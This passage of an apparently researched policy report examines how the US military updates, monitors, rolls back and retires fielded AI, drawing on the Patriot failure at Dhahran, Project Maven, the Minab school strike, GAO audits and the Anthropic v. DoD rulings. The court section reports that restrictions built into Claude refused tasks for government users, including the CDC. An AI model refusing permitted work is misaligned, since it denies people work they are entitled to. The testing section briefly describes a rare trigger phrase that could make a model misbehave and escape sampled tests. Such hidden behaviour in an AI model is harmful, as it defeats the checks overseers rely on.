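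After a model is retrained and tested, officials have to approve the new version, and approval can take longer than the engineering. Cameron Stanley, the DoD's chief digital and AI officer, called permission to test and operate on military networks one of the "clear bottlenecks", according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). A new product could take 18 months to get from the first call for proposals to an authorization to operate. A retrained model inside an authorized system should need much less time if the authorization allows for retraining.

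The program office then sends out the update and checks which systems have installed it. Suppose it has 40 drones, of which 31 report the new version, 6 report the old one and 3 report nothing. The office should assume that the last 3 have the old version until it hears otherwise. It also needs to know each system's settings. Floyd expected units to use different models in different regions, and described a control that lets operators choose how confident the model must be before it shows a mark. If one analyst sets the control to 80% and another sets it to 20%, they will see very different marks from identical software.

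To roll back an update, the office needs the old model and the equipment it was tested with. If a new vehicle-detection model arrived with a new camera, reinstalling the old model creates a combination that nobody has tested. The office can avoid this by keeping some old cameras, or by testing the old model with the new camera before it needs to roll back.

When a military retires a system, someone has to remove every copy, including any that allies hold, and tell the users what to use instead. The test reports and version records should be kept, because an investigator may ask for them years later.

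### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot did not use machine learning, but the case is unusually useful because Congress's audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office, established both the fault and the timeline in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

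After the radar first detected a Scud, the computer predicted where the missile would appear next and processed only signals from that area, which engineers call the range gate. The prediction depended on the Scud's speed and on the time. The system's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer converted the count into seconds with only 24 bits of precision. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the computer lost about 0.000000095 seconds with every tick. After 100 hours, or 3,600,000 ticks:

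3,600,000 × 0.00000009537 s ≈ 0.3433 s

0.3433 s × 2,000 m/s ≈ 687 m

The range gate was therefore 687 metres from where it should have been. (The speed of 2,000 metres per second is the one implied by GAO's distances. The Scud speed that GAO gives elsewhere, 3,750 miles per hour, would make the shift about 575 metres.) GAO's figures show how the error grew:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
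|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours, the Scud was outside the range gate and the system could no longer track it. The Army learned of the problem two weeks before the attack:

| Date in 1991 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 February | The Patriot Project Office in Alabama receives Israeli data that show a 20% shift after 8 hours |
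| 16 February | The office releases software that compensates for the clock error |
| 21 February | The office warns users about very long run times and tells them that new software is on its way |
| 25 February | The battery at Dhahran, after more than 100 hours of running, fails to track the Scud |
| 26 February | The new software reaches Dhahran |

Monitoring worked only because Israeli commanders had attached data recorders to their Patriots. US commanders had decided against using recorders because they feared the devices could shut the system down. Engineers released a correction just five days after the data arrived, but delivery took another ten days because the Army had to arrange air and ground transport in wartime.

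The worst failure was in the risk assessment. Designers had built the Patriot to defend against aircraft in Europe and to run for only a few hours in one place, so running it for days against Scuds was a material change. The project office assumed that nobody ran a battery for that long. It also never used the Israeli data to work out when the Patriot would stop tracking. Those data showed a shift of 20% after 8 hours. The shift grows in proportion to time and the system loses its target at 50%, so it would stop tracking after 8 × 50/20 = 20 hours. The message of 21 February did not define "very long".

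Crews could have reset the clock by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds. Restarting every eight hours would have taken less than five minutes a day and kept the shift to about 55 metres. The Army could have sent that instruction four days before the attack, without waiting for a plane.

GAO's account does not prove that the battery would have destroyed the Scud had it tracked the missile, because interceptors can miss. The Army changed the Patriot's software six times during the conflict, and GAO examined the change that arrived too late, so its account does not show how often late updates cause harm. Each installation shut a battery down for at least one to two hours, so a battery that installed all six changes was out of action for at least 6 to 12 hours. A commander expecting an attack would have had some reason to delay an installation.

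### Project Maven's early retraining

Maven's first deployment shows how much a model can change in its first days of use. The algorithm correctly identified people, cars and buildings in drone video about 60% of the time after a few days and around 80% after just over a week, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). The team refined the algorithm six times in about eight days. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, explained that the new location had more scrub, fewer buildings and animals that had not appeared in some of the training video.

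Accounts differ on other details. Government Executive places the deployment in the Middle East, but Floyd, whom Defense Daily also quotes, spoke of Africa Command and of six retrainings in five days.

The rise is encouraging evidence for retraining on local data, but the officials gave no sample sizes. A rise from 60% to 80% would be too large to attribute to chance if analysts had checked 100 objects each time, but chance could easily explain it if they had checked only 20. The figures also cover only one place, so the final version may have become worse in the regions where the team had collected its original video.

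Later figures come from the press and from Manson's book. Besides the 2024 figures described earlier (about 60% overall and below 30% in bad weather), *Point, click, destroy* gives rates by country. Models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. By the earlier formula for hand counts, about a dozen verified cases would be enough to detect such a large fall, so a unit that checks even one day's video should notice it.

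These rates don't show that Maven declined from 80% in 2017 to 60% in 2024. Maven had many models, and "success" could mean finding a person in one test and naming the right type of vehicle in another.

### Updates during the war in Ukraine

Maven's algorithms also performed poorly in Ukrainian snow and on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Developers can anticipate snow and collect winter footage in advance, but battle damage is harder to prepare for because it creates new shapes as the war goes on. The right label may also depend on how it will be used, since someone counting wrecks would still count a tank without a turret as a tank, while someone choosing targets would not.

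Drone makers in Ukraine also have to respond to an enemy who is trying to defeat their product. When Russian units jam a new radio band, a drone that worked last month may lose its link, and its makers have to change the radio, the navigation software or both. Russian makers face the same problem from Ukrainian jamming. Soldiers and manufacturers have described this cycle many times, but they rarely say how many updates failed or what tests came before them. Their accounts are good evidence that an enemy can force frequent updates, but they provide little basis for judging how much testing a unit can safely skip.

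Shanahan, by then retired, expected AI updates "in hours and days, not months and years", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. He doubted that every wartime update could go back to a central test facility and suggested training people to test AI within units. That would help with a jammed drone, because the unit can test the update on the drone under the same jamming. But a unit can't easily check whether the update has made the drone worse on another front, so a central team still has to repeat the earlier tests.

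### Faster updates for the Navy's underwater vehicles

The US Navy has tried to speed up the whole process of updating the AI models on its underwater mine-hunting drones. It was concerned that the models were inaccurate and slow to adapt, according to Verdict (2024). In 2022 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, chose five companies to build tools for tracking, changing and redeploying the models under Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations).

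In a practical trial at an exercise in the fall of 2023, the Navy collected sensor data, trained new models against a wider range of threats and returned them to the operators. The tools cut update time by 97%, according to Edwards in *DIU, Navy Issue Success Memos to 5 Machine Learning Operations Toolset Providers*. An update used to take up to six months, according to Stone (2026) in *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options to counter Iranian mines*, and Domino Data Lab, one of the five companies, says it now takes days. On its website, Domino says that deploying a model to the vehicles takes six days, down from six months, and that retraining takes six days, down from twelve months.

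Six days is about 3% of six months, so the 97% reduction DIU reports agrees with the company's deployment figure. But "up to six months" describes the slowest of the old updates. If a typical one took two months, the reduction would still be about 90%.

The public figures measure the speed of updates but not the share of mines found before and after an update, and a faster pipeline could deliver a worse model sooner. Testers who want to rule out a miss rate above 5% need about 59 independent passes over practice mines without a miss. At ten passes a day, that takes six days, the whole length of the new cycle, though the Navy may test in parallel or rely partly on stored sonar recordings.

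Domino's chief operating officer, Thomas Robinson, told Stone that vehicles trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz in a week instead of a year. This was a supplier's hypothetical example. It works only if the Navy already has sonar images of Iranian mines or something close to them, because faster software doesn't shorten the time it takes to get the first good images.

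The Navy has kept paying for the work. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) covered a follow-on deal, and the Navy awarded a contract worth up to $99.7 million in April 2026, while it was clearing mines from the strait. The growing budget suggests the Navy finds the tools useful, but the contracts don't show how the tools performed in tests.

### Maven in the Iran campaign

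By 2026 the name Maven also referred to the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources on one map and helps staff plan strikes. In the war with Iran that began on 28 February, US forces used it on a very large scale. Official figures include:

- 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, according to Stanley
- about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September, according to a senior research official whom Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes
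- at one point, about 20 billion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models process), a figure that a Pentagon spokesperson gave for Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*

All of these measure use rather than accuracy. Stanley said his office tested its algorithms diligently, but the Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of what the system had produced in the campaign.

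CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* credits the platform with helping to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before it. According to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the White House said that all the targets were legitimate, while newspapers reported the destruction of civilian facilities. Former officials told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the people behind the systems may have been unable to keep up and that the systems had largely performed as programmed, though this is a weak assurance for models that learn from examples.

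### The school strike at Minab

On the first day of the war, two US missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Military investigators began interviewing service members in March, according to The Jerusalem Post, citing CNN (*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not published them in September, when officials described them to Bloomberg.

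凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the US reporting, explains how the error persisted. US intelligence had listed the site as a military facility years earlier. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent target information. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence.

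If this account is right, retraining Maven's models would not have prevented the strike, because the error was in the data that staff gave the system. As at Dhahran, a correction did not reach the people who needed it, but this one had existed for more than six years. It was also easy to miss one source, because Maven had 179 data sources at Central Command in 2024, according to Manson's reporting, which CSIS cites.

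An expiry condition on target records could have caught the error, for example by dropping a target from the strike list if nobody had compared it with new imagery in the past year. With 13,000 targets in 38 days, staff would have had about 340 to check each day. At half an hour each, that is 170 hours of work a day, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts, which is manageable for an organization with more than 100,000 Maven users. Staff could also have checked the first day's targets before the war began.

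It isn't clear from this case how much each cause contributed. According to Erfan, the investigators also blamed staffing cuts, and the public knows their findings only through officials who spoke to reporters. Breaking Defense points out that such deadly errors also happened before AI, so one strike doesn't show whether Maven made them more common. The account still suggests that some staff relied on a check that the system's maker had never promised.

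### Versions, rollback and retirement in practice

Keeping track of versions is much harder for Maven than for 40 drones, because the platform's tools let even users with little training build applications and AI agents for their own work. If users have built 2,000 of these and a new language model breaks 2%, then 40 stop working properly, and the program office may not know they exist. The office needs a list of these applications and agents, and their owners, before it changes the model.

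It has been hard for outsiders to identify the platform's language model. CSIS wrote in the spring of 2026 that Anthropic's Claude had powered the platform's language functions up to then. In June, a government court filing disclosed that xAI's Grok model was already in use within Project Maven, according to Geo News' *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026). Both can be true, since Maven can use several models. But to explain a bad recommendation, an investigator has to know which model and version produced it, and from which data. The simplest way to ensure this is to have the system store those details with every answer.

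More suppliers can make it easier to switch after a failure. In May the department raised the number of AI vendors authorized for its most highly classified networks from one to eight (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*). However, a second model can serve as a fallback only if testers have already tried it with the same tools and data. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said he couldn't "just turn on a few other models that easily" to replace Claude.

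Replacing old systems also removes fallbacks. Stanley told a September conference that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems, Defense One reports. Working from one screen instead of eight saves staff a lot of work, but if the whole platform fails, returning to last week's version won't help. Units then need another way to do the job, such as one of the old systems or a manual procedure that they practise a few times a year.

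Models can also stay in use after the companies maintaining them leave. Google left Maven in 2019 after its employees protested, but the project kept using Google's algorithms, which another company maintained. Apple bought that company in early 2020 and ended its Maven work, according to Lawfare. A model that loses its maintainer keeps producing marks as before, so users see no sign that anything is wrong.

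Like the IEEE framework, Shanahan's *The Need for A Lifecycle Approach to AI-Enhanced Autonomy* presents a choice between reuse and retirement at the end of a system's life, but it gives no conditions for making that choice. Losing the maintainer would be a good condition to include. For the vehicle finder, a rule could bar units from taking it to a new region once nobody is maintaining it, and require them to stop using it after six months unless the office finds a new maintainer.

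### Weighing slow updates against bad ones

Shanahan told an audience that AI becomes outdated without regular updates in a conflict and can be worse than having none, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He also called it risky to rush systems out for fear of losing to China, because troops would find the faults in battle. In his own paper, he advises against using advanced AI for the first time in combat.

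The balance depends on how quickly an office would notice a bad update. Suppose 200 military vehicles pass the vehicle finder in the dusty region each week, and it misses 60. A good update would reduce the misses to 20 a week, and a bad one would raise them to 100. One update in five is bad. Testing takes two weeks and always finds the bad ones.

- If the office tests first, it delays a good update by two weeks, which means 80 extra misses. Four updates in five are good, so the average cost is 64 missed vehicles per update.
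- If it releases the update at once, a bad one causes 40 extra misses a week until someone rolls it back. One update in five is bad, so the average cost is 8 missed vehicles for each week that a bad update stays in service.

Releasing at once is therefore better if the office can detect and remove a bad update within eight weeks. An office that checks 20 vehicles a week by hand would usually notice the fall within three weeks, at an average cost of 24. An office that checks none by hand might leave a bad update in place for a year, at an average cost of 416. A fast release policy, such as the DoD's 30-day target for new frontier models, is much safer in an office that already monitors its systems and can roll them back.

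The trade-off is different for the armed drone. If a bad update makes it attack a tractor, rolling the update back a week later does not undo the attack, and finding more trucks does not compensate for it. The office should finish testing the update before fielding it and restrict the drone in the meantime.

In the public record, Dhahran and Minab both involved corrections that failed to arrive, and none of these cases is a military accident caused by a bad update. This doesn't show that bad updates are rare, because an office can withdraw one before anyone outside hears of it. In laboratory comparisons, new versions regularly fail on cases that the old ones got right.

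Offices can often reduce the risk of waiting for an update by issuing a temporary rule. The rule for the Patriot was to restart the system, and the rule for the vehicle finder is that analysts watch the dusty roads themselves. As soon as an office confirms a fault, it should look for such a rule and send it to the units with a specific limit, such as eight hours between restarts, while the engineers work on the update.

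## What audits and policy reviews found about who does the work

A temporary rule, such as restarting a Patriot every eight hours, helps only if someone has the job of finding the fault, writing the rule and sending it to the units. Two official reviews of the DoD, a university study of its software-buying rules, and the court cases between the department and Anthropic all deal with who has these jobs. None of them involved testing a fielded system, so they are evidence about offices, plans and contracts.

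### Ten uses of AI out of 378

The newest review is *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026 by Congress's audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO). It covers "responsible AI", the DoD's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy while adopting it quickly. GAO sent a questionnaire to ten DoD components (services, agencies and commands) and asked each about one use of AI. The ten included all the main services, three agencies and two commands, according to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an account of the review on the blog Bot Mutiny. The uses included agentic AI and automatic target recognition, which is close to what the vehicle finder does.

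GAO collected the answers between 12 June and 14 August 2025. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives these results:

| Subject | Answers from ten components |
|---|---|
| Requirements that match the department's responsible-AI tenets | Four had none for the system in question |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven expected it; three didn't know |
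| Operational risks | Six had identified some; four had not |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up in guidance |

More components had an oversight body than had identified any operational risks. That is a bad sign for the repeated risk assessments the toolkit recommends, because a component that hasn't identified any risks has no list to update.

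"Don't know" is weaker evidence than "no", because the person who filled in the form may not have been the one planning the monitoring, and some of the systems may have been far from fielding. But engineers have to build in the equipment that monitoring needs. If nobody arranges for the vehicle finder's drones to store sampled video, analysts will have nothing to check by hand a year later.

The four systems without requirements that match the tenets are harder to interpret. The tenets are six broad aims that the deputy secretary set in 2021. A program could require its model to find 85 of every 100 vehicles in dust, a good reliability requirement, without anyone having linked it to a tenet. The answer therefore shows more about whether staff connected their requirements to the policy than about whether the requirements were good.

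GAO puts the department's total at 378 reported uses in February 2026, and officials thought the real number was probably higher. The ten systems weren't a random sample, and GAO warns against generalizing from them. Even in a random sample of ten, three "don't knows" would fit any true share from about 7% to 65%, or between 25 and 247 of the 378. The rest of the department may be doing worse if components put forward the systems they were proudest of, or better if they put forward their most experimental ones.

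Ten cases are enough to show that a problem exists. Three years after the department published a plan for responsible AI, at least three components could not say whether anyone would monitor a particular AI system's outputs. Individual comments also show problems. Bot Mutiny reports that the Marine Corps could not get the responsible-AI tools in its classified environment, and that the Air Force complained that suppliers' proprietary models revealed too little about their data and algorithms.

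The answers also predate two rule changes. The January 2026 strategy redefined responsible AI as using models free from suppliers' restrictions on lawful military uses, so a later survey might measure components against different aims. The September 2026 software instruction required continuous monitoring of performance benchmarks. A good follow-up would ask the same ten components for the date and result of their last monitoring check.

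### Staff, a council and unfinished policies

According to GAO, the DoD's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) issues guidance on AI, and the department's components carry it out. A division within the CDAO is supposed to help them with testing, risk assessment and monitoring, but it had filled only three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026, a figure that *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also reports. Officials thought the division was unlikely to hire anyone while the CDAO was restructuring.

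The division has three people for 378 uses, or one for every 126. Nobody expects them to inspect every system, but even one day of advice per use each year would take each person 126 working days, more than half of their time. In April 2026 the department's records listed 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 responsible-AI plan as incomplete.

The components were supposed to learn from each other through a Responsible AI Working Council. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because officials gave priority to other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four components told GAO that collaboration would have helped with problems they had during those months. The Air Force, for example, was building its own oversight structure and had trouble getting examples of what others did. The council has met since then, but it has no charter that sets out its duties or how often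 it must meet.

GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and deal with the division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both by email, and EconoTimes reports that both remain open, with no completion date. Both recommendations are sensible but modest. A charter could stop the council from lapsing again, but it wouldn't give the three uncertain components someone to monitor their systems.

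The department's record gives some reason to doubt that agreement will lead to quick action. In an earlier review, GAO asked for a timeline for defining and identifying the department's AI workforce. The department partly agreed. It planned to assign codes to the new types of job by September 2026, but said it needed more money to do everything. By September 2025, it had given GAO no further information. In the new report, GAO suggests that Congress consider ordering the department to act on older recommendations like this one.

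The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s* (2024) found confusion about roles. Evaluators had planned to examine how the CDAO buys and develops AI products as well as its strategy and policy, but they narrowed the work to strategy and policy after finding that basic documents were missing. A directive defining the CDAO's role was due by 1 June 2022 but was still a draft two years later. Officials attributed the delay to the amount of coordination needed and a shortage of staff to publish policy. Both the CDAO and the department's chief information office said the lack of a directive had caused confusion about what the CDAO was responsible for.

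The department has fixed part of this. The inspector general closed one recommendation in November 2024, after the CDAO produced a plan for carrying out its AI strategy. The other recommendation required publication of the directive and a more detailed instruction. The inspector general called it "resolved", which in an audit means only that management had agreed to act or proposed a way to do so. GAO now cites a directive that sets out the CDAO's responsibilities, so the first document exists. It is unclear whether the instruction has been published, so the recommendation may still be open.

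The CDAO used to report to the deputy secretary, but since August 2025 it has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering. This may give the CDAO more influence over new technology, but it also puts another official between it and the deputy secretary, who could settle its disputes with the services.

### A smaller test office

In a memo of 28 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive, about half its previous size. He cited an internal review that found some of the office's functions were redundant and others were not required by statute.

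Few requirements to re-test fielded AI are written into law. An office that puts its legally required work first will therefore protect time for initial operational testing, and may have little left to re-test the vehicle finder's third update.

The cut reduces the number of people who can read a service's plan and object to it. It doesn't affect the people who run most of the tests, because they work for the services. If the office reviews the plans of 200 programs, going from 94 people to 46 raises the load from about two programs per person to more than four. With twice as many plans to read, a reviewer may miss a flaw they would probably have noticed with more time, such as a plan that calls for new tests only once the vehicle finder misses half of all vehicles.

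The director's office is valuable mainly because it doesn't share a service's interest in passing a system the service has promised to its units. Hegseth reasonably argued that the services test too and that duplicate reviews take time. If two offices ask for the same data in different formats, cutting one of them loses little.

### What a program office has to piece together

Even a well-staffed program office has to know what the rules require. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined the Software Acquisition Pathway, the DoD's main route for buying software. During planning, the office writes strategies for buying, testing, securing and supporting the software. During execution, developers build and release it in short cycles.

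The two researchers, from Purdue University, made up two hypothetical acquisition programs, one for AI and one for conventional software. They divided each into small episodes and followed them through the planning documents, decisions and reviews. At each point they judged whether the rules gave explicit, partial or no support for matters especially important to AI, such as the quality of training data and changes in a model over time. Comparing the two programs helped them distinguish problems specific to AI from the ordinary problems of buying software.

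The core rules consistently supported general cybersecurity and modular software design, but they gave little or no direction on lifecycle management, such as tracing model versions, deciding when to retrain or dealing with drift. Supplementary documents filled only some of these gaps. A program office can therefore find out fairly easily how to keep its security authorization current, but it will have more trouble finding out when it must check that the model still works.

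Lugo and Davis conclude that the controls for AI sit in separate supplementary documents instead of in the plans that program offices actually write, so each office has to interpret them for itself. Their list of main documents has 20 entries. An army office could ignore the Air Force and Navy rules, which leaves 18. To plan for one camera swap on the vehicle finder's drone, it might need to consult:

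- the engineering instruction, because the hardware changes
- the testing instruction, for the re-test
- the support instruction, because a technician will make the swap as routine maintenance
- the cybersecurity instruction, in case the new camera affects the authorization to operate
- the intellectual property instruction, if the model needs retraining and the supplier owns it
- the Responsible AI Toolkit, for the new risk assessment

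An experienced office could do this in a few days. An office doing it for the first time might miss one, and two offices could reach different conclusions about the same camera.

The study has limits. Its programs are invented and it covers only planning, so it can't show how often real offices miss something. The list of documents dates from November 2025, before the September 2026 software instruction, and it leaves out Manual 5000.101, which covers monitoring and re-testing, so the rules may have been somewhat better than the ratings suggest. (On the other hand, if researchers who set out to collect the rules left the manual off their main list, a busy program manager could easily overlook it.)

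Lugo and Davis recommend creating a special branch of the pathway for AI and changing the existing planning documents. Changing the documents looks quicker. One extra page in the test strategy could list each event that requires a re-test, who must report it and who must act.

The list also includes M-25-22, a civilian purchasing memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It deals with useful subjects such as data rights and dependence on a single supplier, but it does not cover AI bought as a component of a national security system. Under federal law, these systems include those used for intelligence, for command and control, or as an integral part of a weapon. The vehicle finder produces intelligence from drone video, so the memorandum almost certainly doesn't apply to it, though it can apply to a DoD chatbot for payroll questions. A program office may still copy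 the memorandum's terms into a contract for a military system, but the memorandum doesn't require suppliers to accept them.

### Whether a supplier can change a delivered model

The dispute between Anthropic and the DoD over limits on military use led to two court rulings that also deal with control of a model after delivery. In a memo of 2 March 2026, Under Secretary Emil Michael argued that Anthropic could disable its model, Claude, or alter its behaviour during an operation. He also warned that Claude might drift, or get worse as the company introduced new data.

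In the first ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026), the judge found nothing in the department's record to explain how Anthropic could do any of this. The company had submitted evidence, which the department did not rebut, that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and can't see what users ask. Anthropic doesn't update a deployed Claude model as it would ordinary software, but trains a new model that replaces it completely. Before each new model goes into operational use, the department and the cloud companies that host it run their own tests, comparing its answers with baselines and with human answers.

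Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The judge ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and set aside the company's designation as a supply chain risk under one procurement law.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, two of three appeals judges upheld a second designation, made under a different law. They noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Anthropic had told the court that it had no "kill switch", Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported in April. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department can't use systems that "remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply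 Chain Risk Label* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the law covered deception and sabotage but not a contractor's open enforcement of its own terms. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The two courts applied different laws, but their accounts of the engineering are compatible. Anthropic can't change the copy that the DoD has already tested, but it decides how the next version behaves. The department therefore has to check each replacement after fielding. If it tests the new model properly and can keep the old one for a while, it can manage the supplier's influence. If it has to switch to the new model on the day of release, the supplier's choices take effect before the department can test them.

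Michael's memo also treats two kinds of drift as one. New data at Anthropic can't degrade a static model, but changed inputs in the field can still make its results worse. The DoD uses Claude through partners' platforms, so a partner could also change the standing instructions or search tool around the model. The evidence concerned models delivered into systems the supplier doesn't control, so it doesn't apply to models a supplier runs on its own computers.

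A test report on one edition of Claude is poor evidence about another, even though users may call both "Claude". In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version, which refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this. The DoD mostly used Claude Gov, a separate set of models for national security work.

The judge in California pointed out that the department had not explained why its own testing would fail to reveal hidden biases. Testing could miss them because it only samples a model's behaviour. If a rare phrase makes a model misbehave on one request in 100,000, a test with 3,000 ordinary requests has about a 3% chance of including such a request. This limit applies to every supplier's models, as the government's concession implies, so it is a reason to monitor all of them after deployment and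 does not justify trusting one company's model untested.

The dispute also shows how much time it takes to stop using a model. President Trump told most agencies to stop using Claude at once but gave agencies such as the DoD six months. The department's chief information officer set a limit of 180 days, or about 128 working days, to remove it. In the earlier example of twelve offices, one team could just finish its 120 days of testing in that time if the department already had the replacement and a complete list of the jobs.

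### What a contract has to settle

A program office has the most bargaining power before it signs. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepted that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate their terms, so both sides of the dispute agree on this much. For the vehicle finder or a hosted language model, the terms might be:

| Subject | Possible term | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
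| Data access | Government owns the field video and its labels; supplier lists the flights and dates behind its training data | Testers unknowingly reuse training video in their test set |
| Logs | System stores the model version and settings with every output, where the government can read them | Nobody can tell which version made a mistake |
| Notice of changes | 30 days before a planned change to weights, instructions, filters or number format; one day after an emergency patch | An unannounced update triggers no re-test |
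| Re-test rights | Government may test the exact version before use and share the results with other offices | The office has to rely on the supplier's own figures |
| Rollback | Old version stays available for 90 days after the new one enters service | The fault is clear but there is nothing to go back to |
| Funding | Fixed price for each retraining; yearly budget for re-tests and hand checks | Money runs out after the first release |

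Testers can't confirm that their test set is independent without knowing what data the developer used. The supplier could provide a digital fingerprint of each training frame, but two nearly identical frames taken a second apart have different fingerprints, so comparing fingerprints would miss the overlap. A list of the flights and dates the training frames came from is less precise but catches more of it.

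The government may also need the right to modify the model. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) argues that the DoD must get intellectual property rights from its contractors to upgrade military AI and ensure that new training data doesn't harm performance, and calls the department's strategy for getting them conflicted. If a contractor leaves, an office without those rights can keep running the existing model, but it needs the weights and the right to retrain them before it can hire another company to update it.

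Notice of a change to a model often has to pass through several companies. If a model maker sells to a software company that sells a planning tool to the army, the army's contract binds only the software company. The software company can't give the army the 30 days' notice it promised if it learns of a change on the day it happens. The main contract should require the same terms in the contracts beneath it. It should also define a material change, because the parties could easily disagree about whether the White House memorandum's ban on unapproved changes covers a small adjustment to a filter.

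The 90-day rollback period covers the twelve weeks that two teams would need in the twelve-office example. If the supplier withdrew the old version after 30 days, several offices would have to choose between an untested model and none. Suppliers can fairly object that keeping an old model running takes up expensive computers, but the office can pay for that. They can also fairly object that an old version may have a known security flaw, and the office can allow an exception for such cases.

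Funding is easy to leave out because the work looks small each week. Assessing the vehicle finder's updates took 110 working days a year, and two hours of hand-checked video a week adds 13. At an assumed $1,000 a day, those 123 days cost $123,000 every year the system is in service. US budget rules separate development money from operation and maintenance money, and retraining could plausibly count as either, so the office should settle which fund pays before the first update arrives.

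The DoD is not well placed to share what its program offices learn. A GAO review of federal AI purchases found that the DoD and three other agencies were not prepared to collect lessons from these purchases because their policies did not require it. GAO gave contract terms on data rights and testing as examples of what agencies could share. Without such sharing, one program office may never see a good rollback term that another has negotiated.

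### Central, service-level and supplier-run work

The best argument for a central office is that many units use the same model. Suppose each job needs ten days of testing, and four of those days cover things that don't depend on the job, such as security, answer format and how much answers vary between runs. If a central team does the common part once for all twelve offices, the total falls from 120 team-days to 76, and two teams could finish in under eight weeks instead of twelve. A central office can also bargain with a large supplier for the whole department.

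The drawback is that everyone depends on an office that may not be able to do the work. When the working council stopped meeting, components lost a source of help at the same time. A division with three people can't test a new language model every two months. A central team can establish that a model is secure, but because it works far from the unit, it needs the unit's own video to find out whether the model misses trucks on dusty roads.

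Leaving most of the work to the services makes sense for weapons and for systems like the vehicle finder, because the services have the drones, the test ranges and the people who know the mission. They also answer for the result, so they have a reason to care when the system misses a truck, and a central office may not. The results vary, though. In GAO's survey, four components had identified no operational risks for the use in question, and a service that wants to field a system quickly tends to judge it leniently.

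Suppliers know their models best. They can often find the cause of a fault in hours because they have the training data and the engineers, and they may have heard of the same fault from another customer. There may be no practical alternative to using the supplier for maintenance and retraining. Monitoring by the supplier is harder to arrange for classified work. Anthropic can't see the DoD's requests to Claude, which protects secrets but also means that it can't notice when the answers get worse. Suppliers also have an interest in reporting that their products still work.

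For a language model that many offices share, dividing the work seems better than any of these alone. The supplier would announce each change and provide its own test results, a central team would test the common features and keep a list of who uses which version, and each service would test the model on its own jobs and decide whether to accept the new version. For the vehicle finder, which only one service uses, the central team has much less to contribute, and the army could do most of the work with occasional outside checks.

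Whatever the arrangement, one person needs the authority to roll back an update. Suppose a new version of the vehicle finder arrives on a Friday, and by Saturday analysts see that it misses trucks under trees. The supplier can prepare the old version but can't order units to install it, and the central team may not be at work until Monday. The unit loses a day if the commander or a duty officer in the program office can order the rollback, but it may use the bad version all week if three offices have to agree first.
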